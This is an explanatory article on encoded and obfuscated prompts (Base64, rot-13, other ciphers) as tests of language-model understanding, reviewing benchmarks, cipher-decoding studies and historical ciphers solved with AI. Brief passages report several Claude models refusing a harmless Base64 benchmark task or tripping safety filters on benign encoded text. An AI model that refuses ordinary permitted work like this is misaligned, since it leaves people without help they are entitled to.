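# Encoded and obfuscated prompts as tests of whether language models understand instructions

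## What are encoded prompts, and what are they meant to test?

An encoded prompt is a request to a language model, rewritten using a reversible rule so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the exact original wording. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People send them encoded prompts partly for fun and partly as a test, because a chatbot that answers a question written in apparent gibberish seems to have done more than match it against familiar phrases.

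The string `V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=` is the question "What is 2 + 3?" in Base64, a standard way to write any data with 64 printable characters. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, reported that chatbots given this string with no explanation answered the question correctly, but not every time. At other times they replied in Base64, decoded the question without answering it, or refused to respond. Decoding the question correctly without answering it at least shows that the model could read the string, while a refusal does not show whether it could.

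### How a language model handles text

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every piece that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on a huge collection of internet text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. A second, shorter phase trains it to answer requests instead of merely continuing them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that the first phase has a lasting effect on how models behave. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks and likely sentences than on rare tasks and unlikely sentences, even when a task has a single right answer and likelihood should not matter. They used simple ciphers as their running example.

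Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often a whole common word or part of a rarer one. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) explains that a fixed procedure cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it, and that the model does not directly observe the characters inside each token. This matters for ciphers because most of them are rules about letters, and a model rarely receives letters one at a time. Ciphertext (the disguised text) also tends to break into short, odd tokens unlike those of the plaintext (the readable original).

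Models can spell words even when each word is a single token. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of 2023, to spell 1,000 such words, and the models scored 99.8% and 99.9%. However, *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on counting and locating letters, found that when models have to locate a letter, the length of the token containing it is the feature most correlated with the results.

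A language model bases each prediction on all the text so far, so it can use intermediate steps it has already written to reach an answer. These steps are called its chain of thought. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) applied this to ciphers. Its plain prompt showed one enciphered word with its solution and asked the model to decode another. Other prompts had the model decode the word one letter at a time, and one of them also supplied each letter's position in the alphabet, so the model did not need to have memorized it.

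Reasoning models do this without such coaching, because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one such model, o1, trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The Swedish edition of the announcement, *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), shows a preview version of o1 working on a cipher without being told the rule. The prompt contained only one decoded example, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" for "Think step by step", and a request to decode a second message.

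GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, identified some groupings and then prompted the user for the rule. The o1 preview found that each disguised word was twice as long as its solution and, after several failed attempts, tried averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters. For example, o and y are letters 15 and 25, their average is 20, and letter 20 is T. The model checked this rule on the rest of the example and applied it to the new message. It first counted 22 letters in the last word, then numbered them one by one and corrected the count to 20. The decoded message was "There are three R's in strawberry." OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but reasoning models have become more common, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

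### Two encodings worked by hand

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255 made of eight binary digits (bits) each. Some systems can carry only basic letters, digits and punctuation, so Base64 uses those characters to represent arbitrary bytes. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines the standard method. It joins the 24 bits of three bytes, splits them into four groups of six, and uses the number in each group to look up a character in a table of 64. Numbers 0 to 25 stand for the capital letters and 26 to 51 for the small letters, followed by the ten digits, "+" and "/". The steps for encoding "Hi!" are shown below.

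```
text          H         i         !
bytes         72        105       33
eight bits    01001000  01101001  00100001

six bits      010010  000110  100100  100001
values        18      6       36      33
output        S       G       k       h
```

In Base64, "Hi!" becomes "SGkh". The first four bits of "i" (0110) go into the "G" and the last four (1001) into the "k", so replacing the "i" with a "u" changes both characters, giving "SHUh". A character's encoding also depends on its position, so three exclamation marks become four different characters, "ISEh". A reader therefore cannot decode Base64 with a simple letter-to-letter table. When the text does not fill its last group of three bytes, the encoder adds zero bits and marks the gap with equals signs, so "Hi" becomes "SGk=". These trailing equals signs make many Base64 strings easy to recognise.

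A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The best-known version, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", with the space and exclamation mark unchanged. S, for example, is letter 19, and 19 + 13 = 32; subtracting 26 leaves 6, which is F. Since 13 is half of 26, applying rot-13 a second time restores the original.

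Shift ciphers, also known as Caesar ciphers, are a type of substitution cipher, which replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed table. A 26-letter alphabet has only 25 shifts that change the text, but about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution tables. Other ciphers keep the letters but change their order. *CipherBank* (2025), a collection of decoding problems for language models, includes both kinds, as well as rules invented for the collection.

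These methods are not secure encryption, which depends on a secret key. Someone who knows the encryption method but lacks the key should be unable to read the message. Base64 has no key. Josefsson warns that it hides passwords from the eye but "does not provide any computational confidentiality", and mentions people who exposed a password because they thought otherwise. A shift cipher does have a key, the size of the shift, but anyone can try all 25 possibilities. In rot-13 the shift is publicly known, and people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers. This openness is an advantage when testing language models, because the ciphertext holds everything a reader needs.

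### Four steps from ciphertext to answer

To respond properly to an encoded prompt, a model has to recognize that the text is encoded and how, decode it, understand what the plaintext asks for, and do it. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) shows all four steps in one visible chain of thought. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots a rot-13 message that decodes to "Can you understand this text? If so, call me by name: Christopher." DeepSeek's model first remarked that the text looked like a cipher, possibly rot-13. It then converted the letters one by one, checking the longer words. Next, it considered whether the user wanted a translation or a reply, and decided to greet the user as Christopher. OpenAI's and Google's chatbots also decoded the message and used the name.

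A model can fail at noticing even when its other abilities are sound. GPT-4o never found the averaging rule, so its ability to apply that rule was not tested. *Rashid* (2026), which disguises real languages with a cipher, asked a model to guess the original language. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

Decoding failures can be harder to spot because the result may still read well. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence encoded with a shift of 12 and told it the shift. The correct plaintext was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." If the sentence had been an instruction, a model could have followed its incorrect decoding faithfully and done something the user hadn't asked for.

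A model can also decode a prompt correctly but misjudge what the sender wants. This is one possible explanation for the chatbots that turned a Base64 question into English and stopped there, although a bare string with no instructions could well be a request for decoding. A model that gets through the first three steps can still fail at the task itself. For example, it may decode "What is 351 times 373?" correctly and get the product wrong. Testers can check for this by also asking the question in plain English. If the model gets it wrong there too, the encoding was not the obstacle.

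*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model given a problem full of stray characters first writes out a clean copy and then solves that. Researchers can test these steps separately by checking whether the chain of thought contains a correct clean copy, and then whether models that write one solve the problem more often. Even a correct copy doesn't show whether the model recognised the rule behind the noise or reached the copy in some less explicit way.

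### The reasoning behind the test

Encoded prompts test for invariance, meaning whether a model responds equally well when a request's wording changes but its information doesn't. Because the encoding is reversible, the encoded request contains exactly the same information as the original. A model that understands the original and can decode the encoded version should therefore respond equally well to both. If its answers depend on familiar wording, it should do badly on the encoded one.

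McCoy and colleagues point out that if a person deciphered one rot-13 message, we might assume that the person knew the method and could handle any other shift or message equally well. Their experiments test whether this assumption holds for language models. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but the invariance argument depends only on the idea that understanding concerns what a request means, not how it looks.

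The argument has two conditions, so a wrong answer does not by itself show whether the model failed to understand the request or failed to decode it. Refusal is another possible explanation. In Sweigart's trial, a safety filter paused the chat with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the older Sonnet 4 also declined to respond. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says that Base64 strings and other encoded data can set off such filters even when the content is harmless. The paused chat is therefore not evidence that Opus 4.6 failed to understand the prompt.

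Recall can also explain success. The internet contains a great deal of Base64 and rot-13, often beside its plaintext, so a model may have memorised that "gur" is "the" without being able to work it out. A related worry is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, chose Caesar ciphers for this reason, since a tester can generate endless new texts, including nonsense words, that require the same decoding skill. This makes it implausible that a model has memorised every answer, though it may still have memorised many common words at the most widely used shifts.

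The second rival explanation is guessing. A model that decodes a few letters reliably can often fill in the rest from its knowledge of English, and *CipherBank* describes models fitting decoded fragments to plausible text instead of following the rule. One of McCoy and colleagues' rot-13 examples seems to show this. The plaintext was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 gave "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". It got the common words right but replaced the unusual name with a more usual one. On an ordinary sentence, guessing this way would have given a fully correct answer.

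A chatbot may also use a tool to decode the prompt. Many chatbots can run short programs, and one line of code decodes Base64 without error. The model must still recognise the encoding and act on the result, but its answer does not show whether it can decode the text itself. Musawi and Lu ruled out tool use for GPT-4o by sending their requests through OpenAI's programming interface with no external tools.

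### Two families of test

The tests so far disguise a message that the model must recover. In the fullest version, the whole prompt is encoded, including the instruction, so the model has to go through all four steps. Sweigart's message and the Base64 sum are examples. Many experiments use a reduced version, where a plain English instruction names the cipher and asks for the plaintext. This tests only decoding, not whether the model would act on the decoded message.

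Other tests leave the instruction readable and change only the spelling or names in the problem. For example, a model could answer "Every dog is an animal. Rex is a dog. Is Rex an animal?" from what it knows about dogs. The puzzle "Every glorp is a tiv. Rex is a glorp. Is Rex a tiv?" has the same logic, but general knowledge no longer helps. This is obfuscation, which means changing the surface of a task, such as its spelling, names or wording, without changing the solution. *Rashid* applies the idea to whole languages. It enciphers a real language so that it looks unfamiliar, gives the model material about the language in the prompt, and measures how much the model learns from it.

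The two kinds of prompt differ in whether the model is supposed to decode them. A model has to decode a rot-13 request before it can respond to it. When "glorp" replaces "dog", the model is supposed to work with the new word as given. Recovering the original word would spoil the test, because the model could then rely on what it already knew about dogs. *Rashid* therefore checked whether a model could break its ciphers and treated failure to do so as the desired result. In a Base64 test, being unable to decode the prompt would count as a failure.

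Re-spelled words don't need decoding, but the way they are split into tokens can still affect the result. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* finds that a model given familiar words as single-character tokens rebuilds the words internally and works with those. An invented spelling gives it no familiar word to rebuild, so a model might do badly on a renamed puzzle because the new words are awkward to process, even if it could follow the reasoning.

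## How well can models read Base64 and ciphers without tools?

Testing a model's own decoding ability requires switching off its tools. Some tests also forbid a written chain of thought, so the model has to regroup the bits internally as it writes each token of its answer. *Base64Bench*, a set of test questions published as a blog post in October 2025, imposed both limits.

### Reading and writing Base64 unaided

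The questions covered 34 kinds of string, with 50 random examples of each. The easiest were common words and phrases such as "Hello World", web addresses, error messages and computer commands. Others were paragraphs of text or identifiers such as "fcc68d92-d476-48a9-9ef6-3557e637acc2", and the hardest were long random strings of up to about 3,200 characters. Models had to encode and decode each string in separate questions, for a total of 3,400. Each question named the task, so a model did not have to notice the Base64 or respond to the string's content.

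The scoring used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a character) that turns one string into another. The normalised Levenshtein similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer string, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the right answer is "stay here" and a model writes "tay here", one insertion fixes the error. The longer string has nine characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Comparing the strings position by position would have marked every character wrong, because the missing "s" shifts all the others one place.

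For encoding questions, the scoring program decoded the model's Base64 and compared the result with the original text. Base64 that would not decode scored zero, even if only a few characters were wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, got 75.9% of the answers exactly right, and its successor Sonnet 4 got 73.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 came next with 65.8%. It ran on the minimal reasoning setting because OpenAI's programming interface does not let users turn its reasoning off completely. Many of the misses were narrow. If answers with a similarity of at least 0.95 count as correct, the two Claude scores rise to 91.6% and 89.7%. On the 36-character identifier above, that threshold would allow at most one wrong character.

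These were the best scores among the models included. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often, though it says they would probably have scored highest.

All but the smallest models were good at encoding common words and technical phrases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, encoded some common words but none of the more random strings, as one would expect if it has mostly memorized fragments. For example, a data record that opens with `{"instance_id":` always begins `eyJpbnN0YW5jZV9pZCI6` in Base64, and the two may have appeared side by side in a model's training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern when it made up a transcript of a programming session that included a Base64 string. The string decoded to a nearly perfect record, except for a long random key with many wrong characters.

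However, the larger models could also convert many strings of random characters, where remembered phrases are no help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 58% of the time, and encoded them perfectly 42% of the time. To get one right, it had to convert more than 40 groups of three characters without error, and there are 238,328 possible groups even if the characters are only letters and digits. The model may have learned the real procedure or a very large table of short groups. Either would let it convert strings it had never seen, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which it learned.

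No model could encode random strings of about 1,700 characters or more, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode any of about 800 characters or more. A model with a working procedure could still fail at these lengths, because small errors add up. If errors are independent, a 58% chance of getting 130 characters right corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.6% per character. At that rate, a model would get only about 3.5% of 800-character strings perfectly right, and fewer than 0.1% of 1,700-character strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fully decode one string of about 1,700 characters, so its errors may come in clusters.

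Most models decoded better than they encoded, but Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) encoded better.

### Ciphers whose rule the model has to find

A harder kind of test gives a model examples of a cipher and leaves it to work out the rule. The averaging cipher that OpenAI used to demonstrate o1 in September 2024 was a test of this kind. Separating the pairs of letters in its example shows why the rule is hard to find:

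```
THINK    oy fj dn is dr
STEP     rt qw ai nr
BY       ac xz
STEP     my nz bh hx
```

Many different pairs average to the same letter. T has 13 possible pairs and appears here as "oy", "qw" and "nz". As a result, no pair occurs twice in the example, even though the word "step" does. Codebreakers usually begin by looking for repeated symbols, but that would not help here, and neither would having memorized rot-13.

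SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the preview version of o1 needed dozens of steps to decode the new message. OpenAI attributes this persistence to reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct its mistakes and drop approaches that were not working. However, this was a single example that OpenAI had chosen for a product announcement.

*CipherBank* measured how often models could decipher text. It has 2,358 problems, made by enciphering 262 plaintexts in nine ways each. The plaintexts are made-up personal and business records averaging 134 characters, and many contain details that no one could guess from context. One describes a man called Peter, who "carries a passport with the number X123456789". Each prompt showed three plaintexts with their ciphertexts and asked the model to decode another ciphertext. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched.

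The table shows the percentage of perfect answers for four models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and the GPT-4o column is for the August 2024 version.

| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Moves letters 13 places: "secret" becomes "frperg" | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 38.2 |
| Atbash | Swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on: "hvxivg" | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
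| Polybius | Replaces each letter with its row and column in a grid | 72.9 | 79.4 | 44.3 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts that a keyword sets | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards: "terces" | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 25.2 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters: "esrcte" | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| DualAvgCode | Replaces each letter with a pair that averages to it | 5.0 | 50.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
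| ParityShift | Alters letters according to whether their codes are odd or even | 58.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| WordShift | Moves the first three characters of each word to its end: "retsec" | 39.1 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| All nine | | 45.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 8.8 |

Reasoning models usually did better than ordinary chatbot models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, came first overall. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Several open models without reasoning training, including Llama 3.3 70B, did just as badly.

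It did seem to help with the averaging cipher, which *CipherBank* modelled on OpenAI's demonstration. The full version of o1 solved half of these problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved a quarter, and no ordinary model got above 5%. The version of o1 tested dates from December 2024, three months after OpenAI published the rule, so the model may have had some familiarity with it. Even with that possible advantage, o1 was less reliable than the demonstration suggests.

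When the text was reversed, o1 recovered only 15% of the plaintexts, though anyone who sees three sentences written backwards will spot the rule. The long, careful copying that follows is probably a bigger obstacle than discovering the rule, especially for a model that receives text in multi-letter tokens. Exact-match scoring also penalizes small errors heavily at this length. A model that gets 99.5% of characters right, with independent errors, will produce a perfect 134-character answer only about half the time.

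The Vigenère cipher was the hardest, although a solver could work out its key from the examples in the prompt. If the keyword sets repeating shifts of 18, 20 and 13 places, "meet" becomes "eyrl", because m moves 18 places to e, the first e moves 20 to y, the second moves 13 to r, and t moves 18 to l. A solver who has both words can count the shifts and see them start to repeat. The three full sentences in each prompt would normally be more than enough for this, but o1 solved only 7% of the problems, and the other models in the table solved fewer than 2%.

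### Stated rules in 2026

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives results for much newer models on simpler tasks. It is a set of inexpensive tests that run repeatedly, so that users can see whether a model gets better or worse after its release. Ten of the tests ask a model to decode one word using a rule stated in the prompt. The models had no tools, but those that reason before answering could still do so. Each had one attempt of up to five minutes.

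In Cummins-Mburu and colleagues' example, the letters run from A = 0 to Z = 25 and the rule is f(x) = 25 − x, which is the Atbash cipher. The ciphertext "HOZBVW" decodes to "SLAYED". H is 7, and 25 − 7 = 18, which is S. Harder tasks multiply the letter's number by one constant, add another and keep the remainder after dividing by 26. For example, with the constants 3 and 5, K is 10, and 3 × 10 + 5 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 9, or J. Other tasks vary the shift with the letter's position in the word.

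Some of the target words contain deliberate spelling mistakes to catch guessing. If the target were "BENHCMARK", its Atbash ciphertext would be "YVMSXNZIP". A model that guessed the word from its first few letters would write "BENCHMARK" and fail. To pass, it has to apply the cipher rule to every letter, even when the result is a less likely word.

Between 17 and 31 August 2026, most of the stronger models got nearly all of these tasks right:

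| Model | Cipher tasks correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

Claude Fable 5's low score probably doesn't measure its decoding ability. The prompts asked for only the decoded word, and the scoring counted any answer with extra text as wrong, even if it contained the right word. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that Anthropic's models often included their reasoning despite this instruction. They defend the strict scoring because they also wanted to test whether models follow directions. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a Claude score therefore combines decoding with instruction following, and readers can't separate the two from the percentage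 alone.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also conclude that logical and arithmetic reasoning are less developed in language models, partly because the average score for ciphers was lower than for some other subjects. The leading models' scores don't support this conclusion. Twelve of the 17 models scored 84% or more on ciphers, and the average includes small models and the formatting failures.

Current models have overcome some of the older failures. In 2023, GPT-4 could decode a sentence into a completely different one even when told the shift was 12. Leading models now apply stated letter rules to single words almost without error, even when the rules are unusual or the words are misspelt. Rot-13 has also become routine. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 answered Sweigart's rot-13 message after seven seconds of reasoning, according to Sweigart's website, Invent with Python (2026). GPT-4o's 3% on Atbash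 dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

*GardenBench* is easier than *CipherBank* because its prompts include the rule and it uses single words, so the jump from 3% to nearly 100% overstates the progress. If errors remain equally rare in longer text, a model that gets 99% of eight-letter words right should perfectly decode roughly 85% of 134-character passages once it knows the rule. That would still be far above the top *CipherBank* score of 45%, but the estimate doesn't cover how often the model would find the rule itself.

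### Breaking ciphers that nobody had solved

Historical ciphers test that, because no one can tell the model the rule, and the answer cannot have been in its training data. They are less controlled in other ways, since the models usually have tools and plenty of time.

Cryptiana (2026), a website on historical ciphers run by the Japanese patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo, recorded an AI failing a very simple puzzle earlier in 2026. The exponents in a formula stood for letters by their position in the alphabet, so that 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 spelled "ENIGMA". But Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, later told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026).

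One enciphered letter, from 1809, was addressed to Auguste de Marmont, a French general stationed on the Adriatic coast. Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to tell Marmont in cipher where the French and allied troops were. Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reports that Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter and had a solution six hours later. Church told AFP that the work had required "very little" knowledge of codebreaking or the period.

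The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports that the model transcribed a poor black-and-white scan, analysed the cipher, wrote programs and compared its results with historical sources. Each stage can go wrong separately. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (2026), a case study of encrypted postcards using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, therefore treats transcribing the image and deciphering the text as two tasks. Church's result shows that a current model with tools can discover an unknown rule, but it gives no figure to compare with the tool-free scores.

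The solution is easy to check, which matters because a language model can produce fluent text without finding the key. Church published the transcription, the key and a program that reproduces the decoding. A wrong key might produce a few words by luck, but Church told Live Science there was "essentially zero chance" that one would produce sensible text across all two dozen lines. The decoded troop numbers and positions also fit the weeks before Austria attacked in April 1809. DeepTech reports that Tomokiyo checked the work, marked the cipher as solved and corrected its listed date of 1807.

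GPT-6 Astra also decoded a German radio message from the First World War, working with a developer known as Prinz. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that the model tried complex keywords until one worked, and that the decoded text matched naval records from 1918. These records are again a check independent of the decoding.

A solution from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is less well supported. In August 2026 the testing company Vals AI asked the model to choose and solve an unsolved cipher, avoiding any that could support many plausible answers. The tester had tried other leading models for months without getting a verified solution. Fable 5.1 chose the Cyphral Distich, a puzzle about 370 years old, and produced an answer in 44 minutes.

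Commenters on *Claude Fable solves a historical cipher* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, pointed to a published refutation. They also examined a proposed solution to a related cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, which appears in a 1652 book. That solution needs a one-page shift partway through. One commenter reported that the Glasgow copy has continuous page numbers, so a missing or duplicated page there cannot explain the shift. Such adjustments make readable output less convincing, because a solver who can change the rule has more ways to reach a sensible phrase.

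Some difficult ciphers remain on Tomokiyo's list, and Tomokiyo told AFP that they could stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help an AI solve them.

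## Do models decode by rule, by memory or by guessing likely text?

A model can give the same answer for an ordinary sentence in rot-13 whether it applies the rule to every letter, recalls familiar words or guesses likely text. To tell these methods apart, researchers need cases where the answers would differ, and shift ciphers are a good source of them.

### What each method predicts

In most reasoning tests, harder problems are also rarer, so a low score could be due to either difficulty or rarity. With a shift cipher, a tester can vary difficulty, rarity and the likelihood of the answer separately.

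Larger shifts are harder to decode, since a solver who counts along the alphabet has to count further for rot-12 than for rot-4. But larger shifts aren't always rarer. McCoy and colleagues found that the most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13. Rot-13 appeared over 100 times as often as rot-12, although the two are about equally hard.

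The tester can also control output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text, because any string can be the plaintext. In these experiments, researchers estimated it with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. A news sentence scores high and a jumble of words scores low, but the same cipher rule applies to both.

Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, set out how accuracy should vary across shifts 1 to 25 under each method:

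| Method | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Applying the rule perfectly | 100% at every shift |
| Counting backwards, with occasional slips | Falls steadily from shift 1 to shift 25 |
| Counting in the shorter direction, with occasional slips | Falls until shift 13, then rises again |
| Remembering examples | High at the common shifts, above all 13, and low elsewhere |
| Guessing likely text | Higher for likely answers than for unlikely ones |

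To see how errors add up, suppose a solver has a 1% chance of error on each place it counts. A seven-letter word at a shift of 1 takes seven counts, so the solver decodes it correctly 93% of the time. That falls to 75% at a shift of 4 and 40% at a shift of 13. At a shift of 25, a solver who only counted backwards would succeed 17% of the time, but one who noticed that moving one place forward also undoes the shift would succeed 93% of the time.

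Rot-13 is the most informative shift because it is the hardest for a solver that can count forward or backward through the alphabet and the easiest for one that relies on memory. A model can also combine methods, in which case its results should show a mix of these patterns.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would depend separately on how common the task is, how likely the correct answer is as text and, more weakly, how likely the input is.

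One test of output probability started with 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices. A language model made a less likely set by replacing some of the words with odd ones that kept the sentences grammatical, and shuffling the words within each new sentence produced the least likely set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each prompt stated how far the letters had been shifted in the alphabet and included one decoded example. With a shift of 13 letters (rot-13), GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

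The choice of shift made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the original sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It stayed below 3% at every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. A solver that can apply the rule at shifts of 1 and 3 should also be able to apply it at 2, so these scores are hard to explain without memory.

The journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added three more models and compared rot-13 with rot-12. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored too close to zero for a comparison. Claude 3 also did well at some rare shifts, which suggests it had a more general method than the others, though its accuracy still peaked at 13.

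GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents, since rot-13 mostly appears on forums and the other two in explanations of ciphers. Explanations also tend to print the plaintext beside the ciphertext, which probably makes them better training material than forum posts that hide spoilers.

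Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, so a solver applying the rule would do equally well at both. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ciphertexts made from the original sentences but encoded only 21% of the sentences correctly. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 21% and 2%. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to the output, which is English when decoding and gibberish when encoding. Alternatively, the models may have seen more examples of decoding than of encoding.

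GPT-4's encoding accuracy also fell, from 21% to 11%, when the English sentence was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this weaker, input-related effect, and it led them to conjecture that GPT-4 had memorized the rot-13 forms of particular words without learning the general function.

The same patterns appeared in tasks that didn't involve ciphers. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which C4 mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting backwards doesn't seem to be harder in itself, because GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often.

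Wrong answers provide more direct evidence of guessing. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one, as in "their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In another sentence, about a plan to collaborate with "otters", it decoded the word as "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

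At rare shifts, the answers had almost nothing to do with the message. GPT-4's rot-10 answers were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct plaintext, compared with about three for rot-13. Many of the rot-10 answers were well-known sayings. The answer to a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### Weighing the letters against the language

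McCoy and colleagues explain these errors using Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations. Applied to decoding, it is:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of a plaintext given the ciphertext, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability of getting this ciphertext if that plaintext is correct. The prior, P(output), is how probable the plaintext is as text, regardless of the ciphertext.

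When the cipher is known, the likelihood is 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for every other. Multiplying the prior by 0 rules out every wrong plaintext, however fluent, so the prior should have no effect. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will also give some likelihood to wrong plaintexts, and the prior can then affect which plaintext the model outputs.

The chanted names show how this could happen. In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so a single letter separates them. Suppose that the model's reading of the ciphertext favours "chanted" by 100 to 1, but that "changed" is 1,000 times as likely in a sentence about names and security. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others:

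```
                              chanted  :  changed
evidence from the letters         100  :  1
prior from the language             1  :  1,000
combined                          100  :  1,000   =   1 : 10
```

The model ends up giving "changed" odds of 10 to 1 over the correct word, which leaves the correct word a probability of about 9%, even though the model decoded the letters fairly well. McCoy and colleagues had set the models to pick the most probable token each time, so a model in this position would always get the word wrong. It would get the word right only if the evidence were stronger than 1,000 to 1.

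Now suppose the sentence did contain "changed". The same quality of reading would favour the correct word by 100 to 1, and the prior would raise that to 100,000 to 1. Even if the model misread the letters and its reading favoured "chanted" by 100 to 1, it would still answer "changed", and the tester would mark it correct. High accuracy on likely sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a cipher.

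The formula also explains why rare shifts are harder. A model that has seen few examples of a shift has weaker evidence to set against the prior. If it cannot decode the ciphertext at all, the evidence barely favors any plaintext over another, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. This is why the model can output a famous quotation. McCoy and colleagues expected a smaller effect from unlikely inputs, because models can often handle a new input that resembles familiar ones.

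In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so any preference has to come from the model. All three had clear preferences. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because Caesar's cipher famously used a shift of 3, while Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely and gave more weight to large shifts.

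This suggests that models can favor certain rules as well as certain messages. However, the answers were numbers, and some of the preference may be for particular numbers, whatever the question. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure decoding accuracy, so their results do not show that these preferences cause mistakes.

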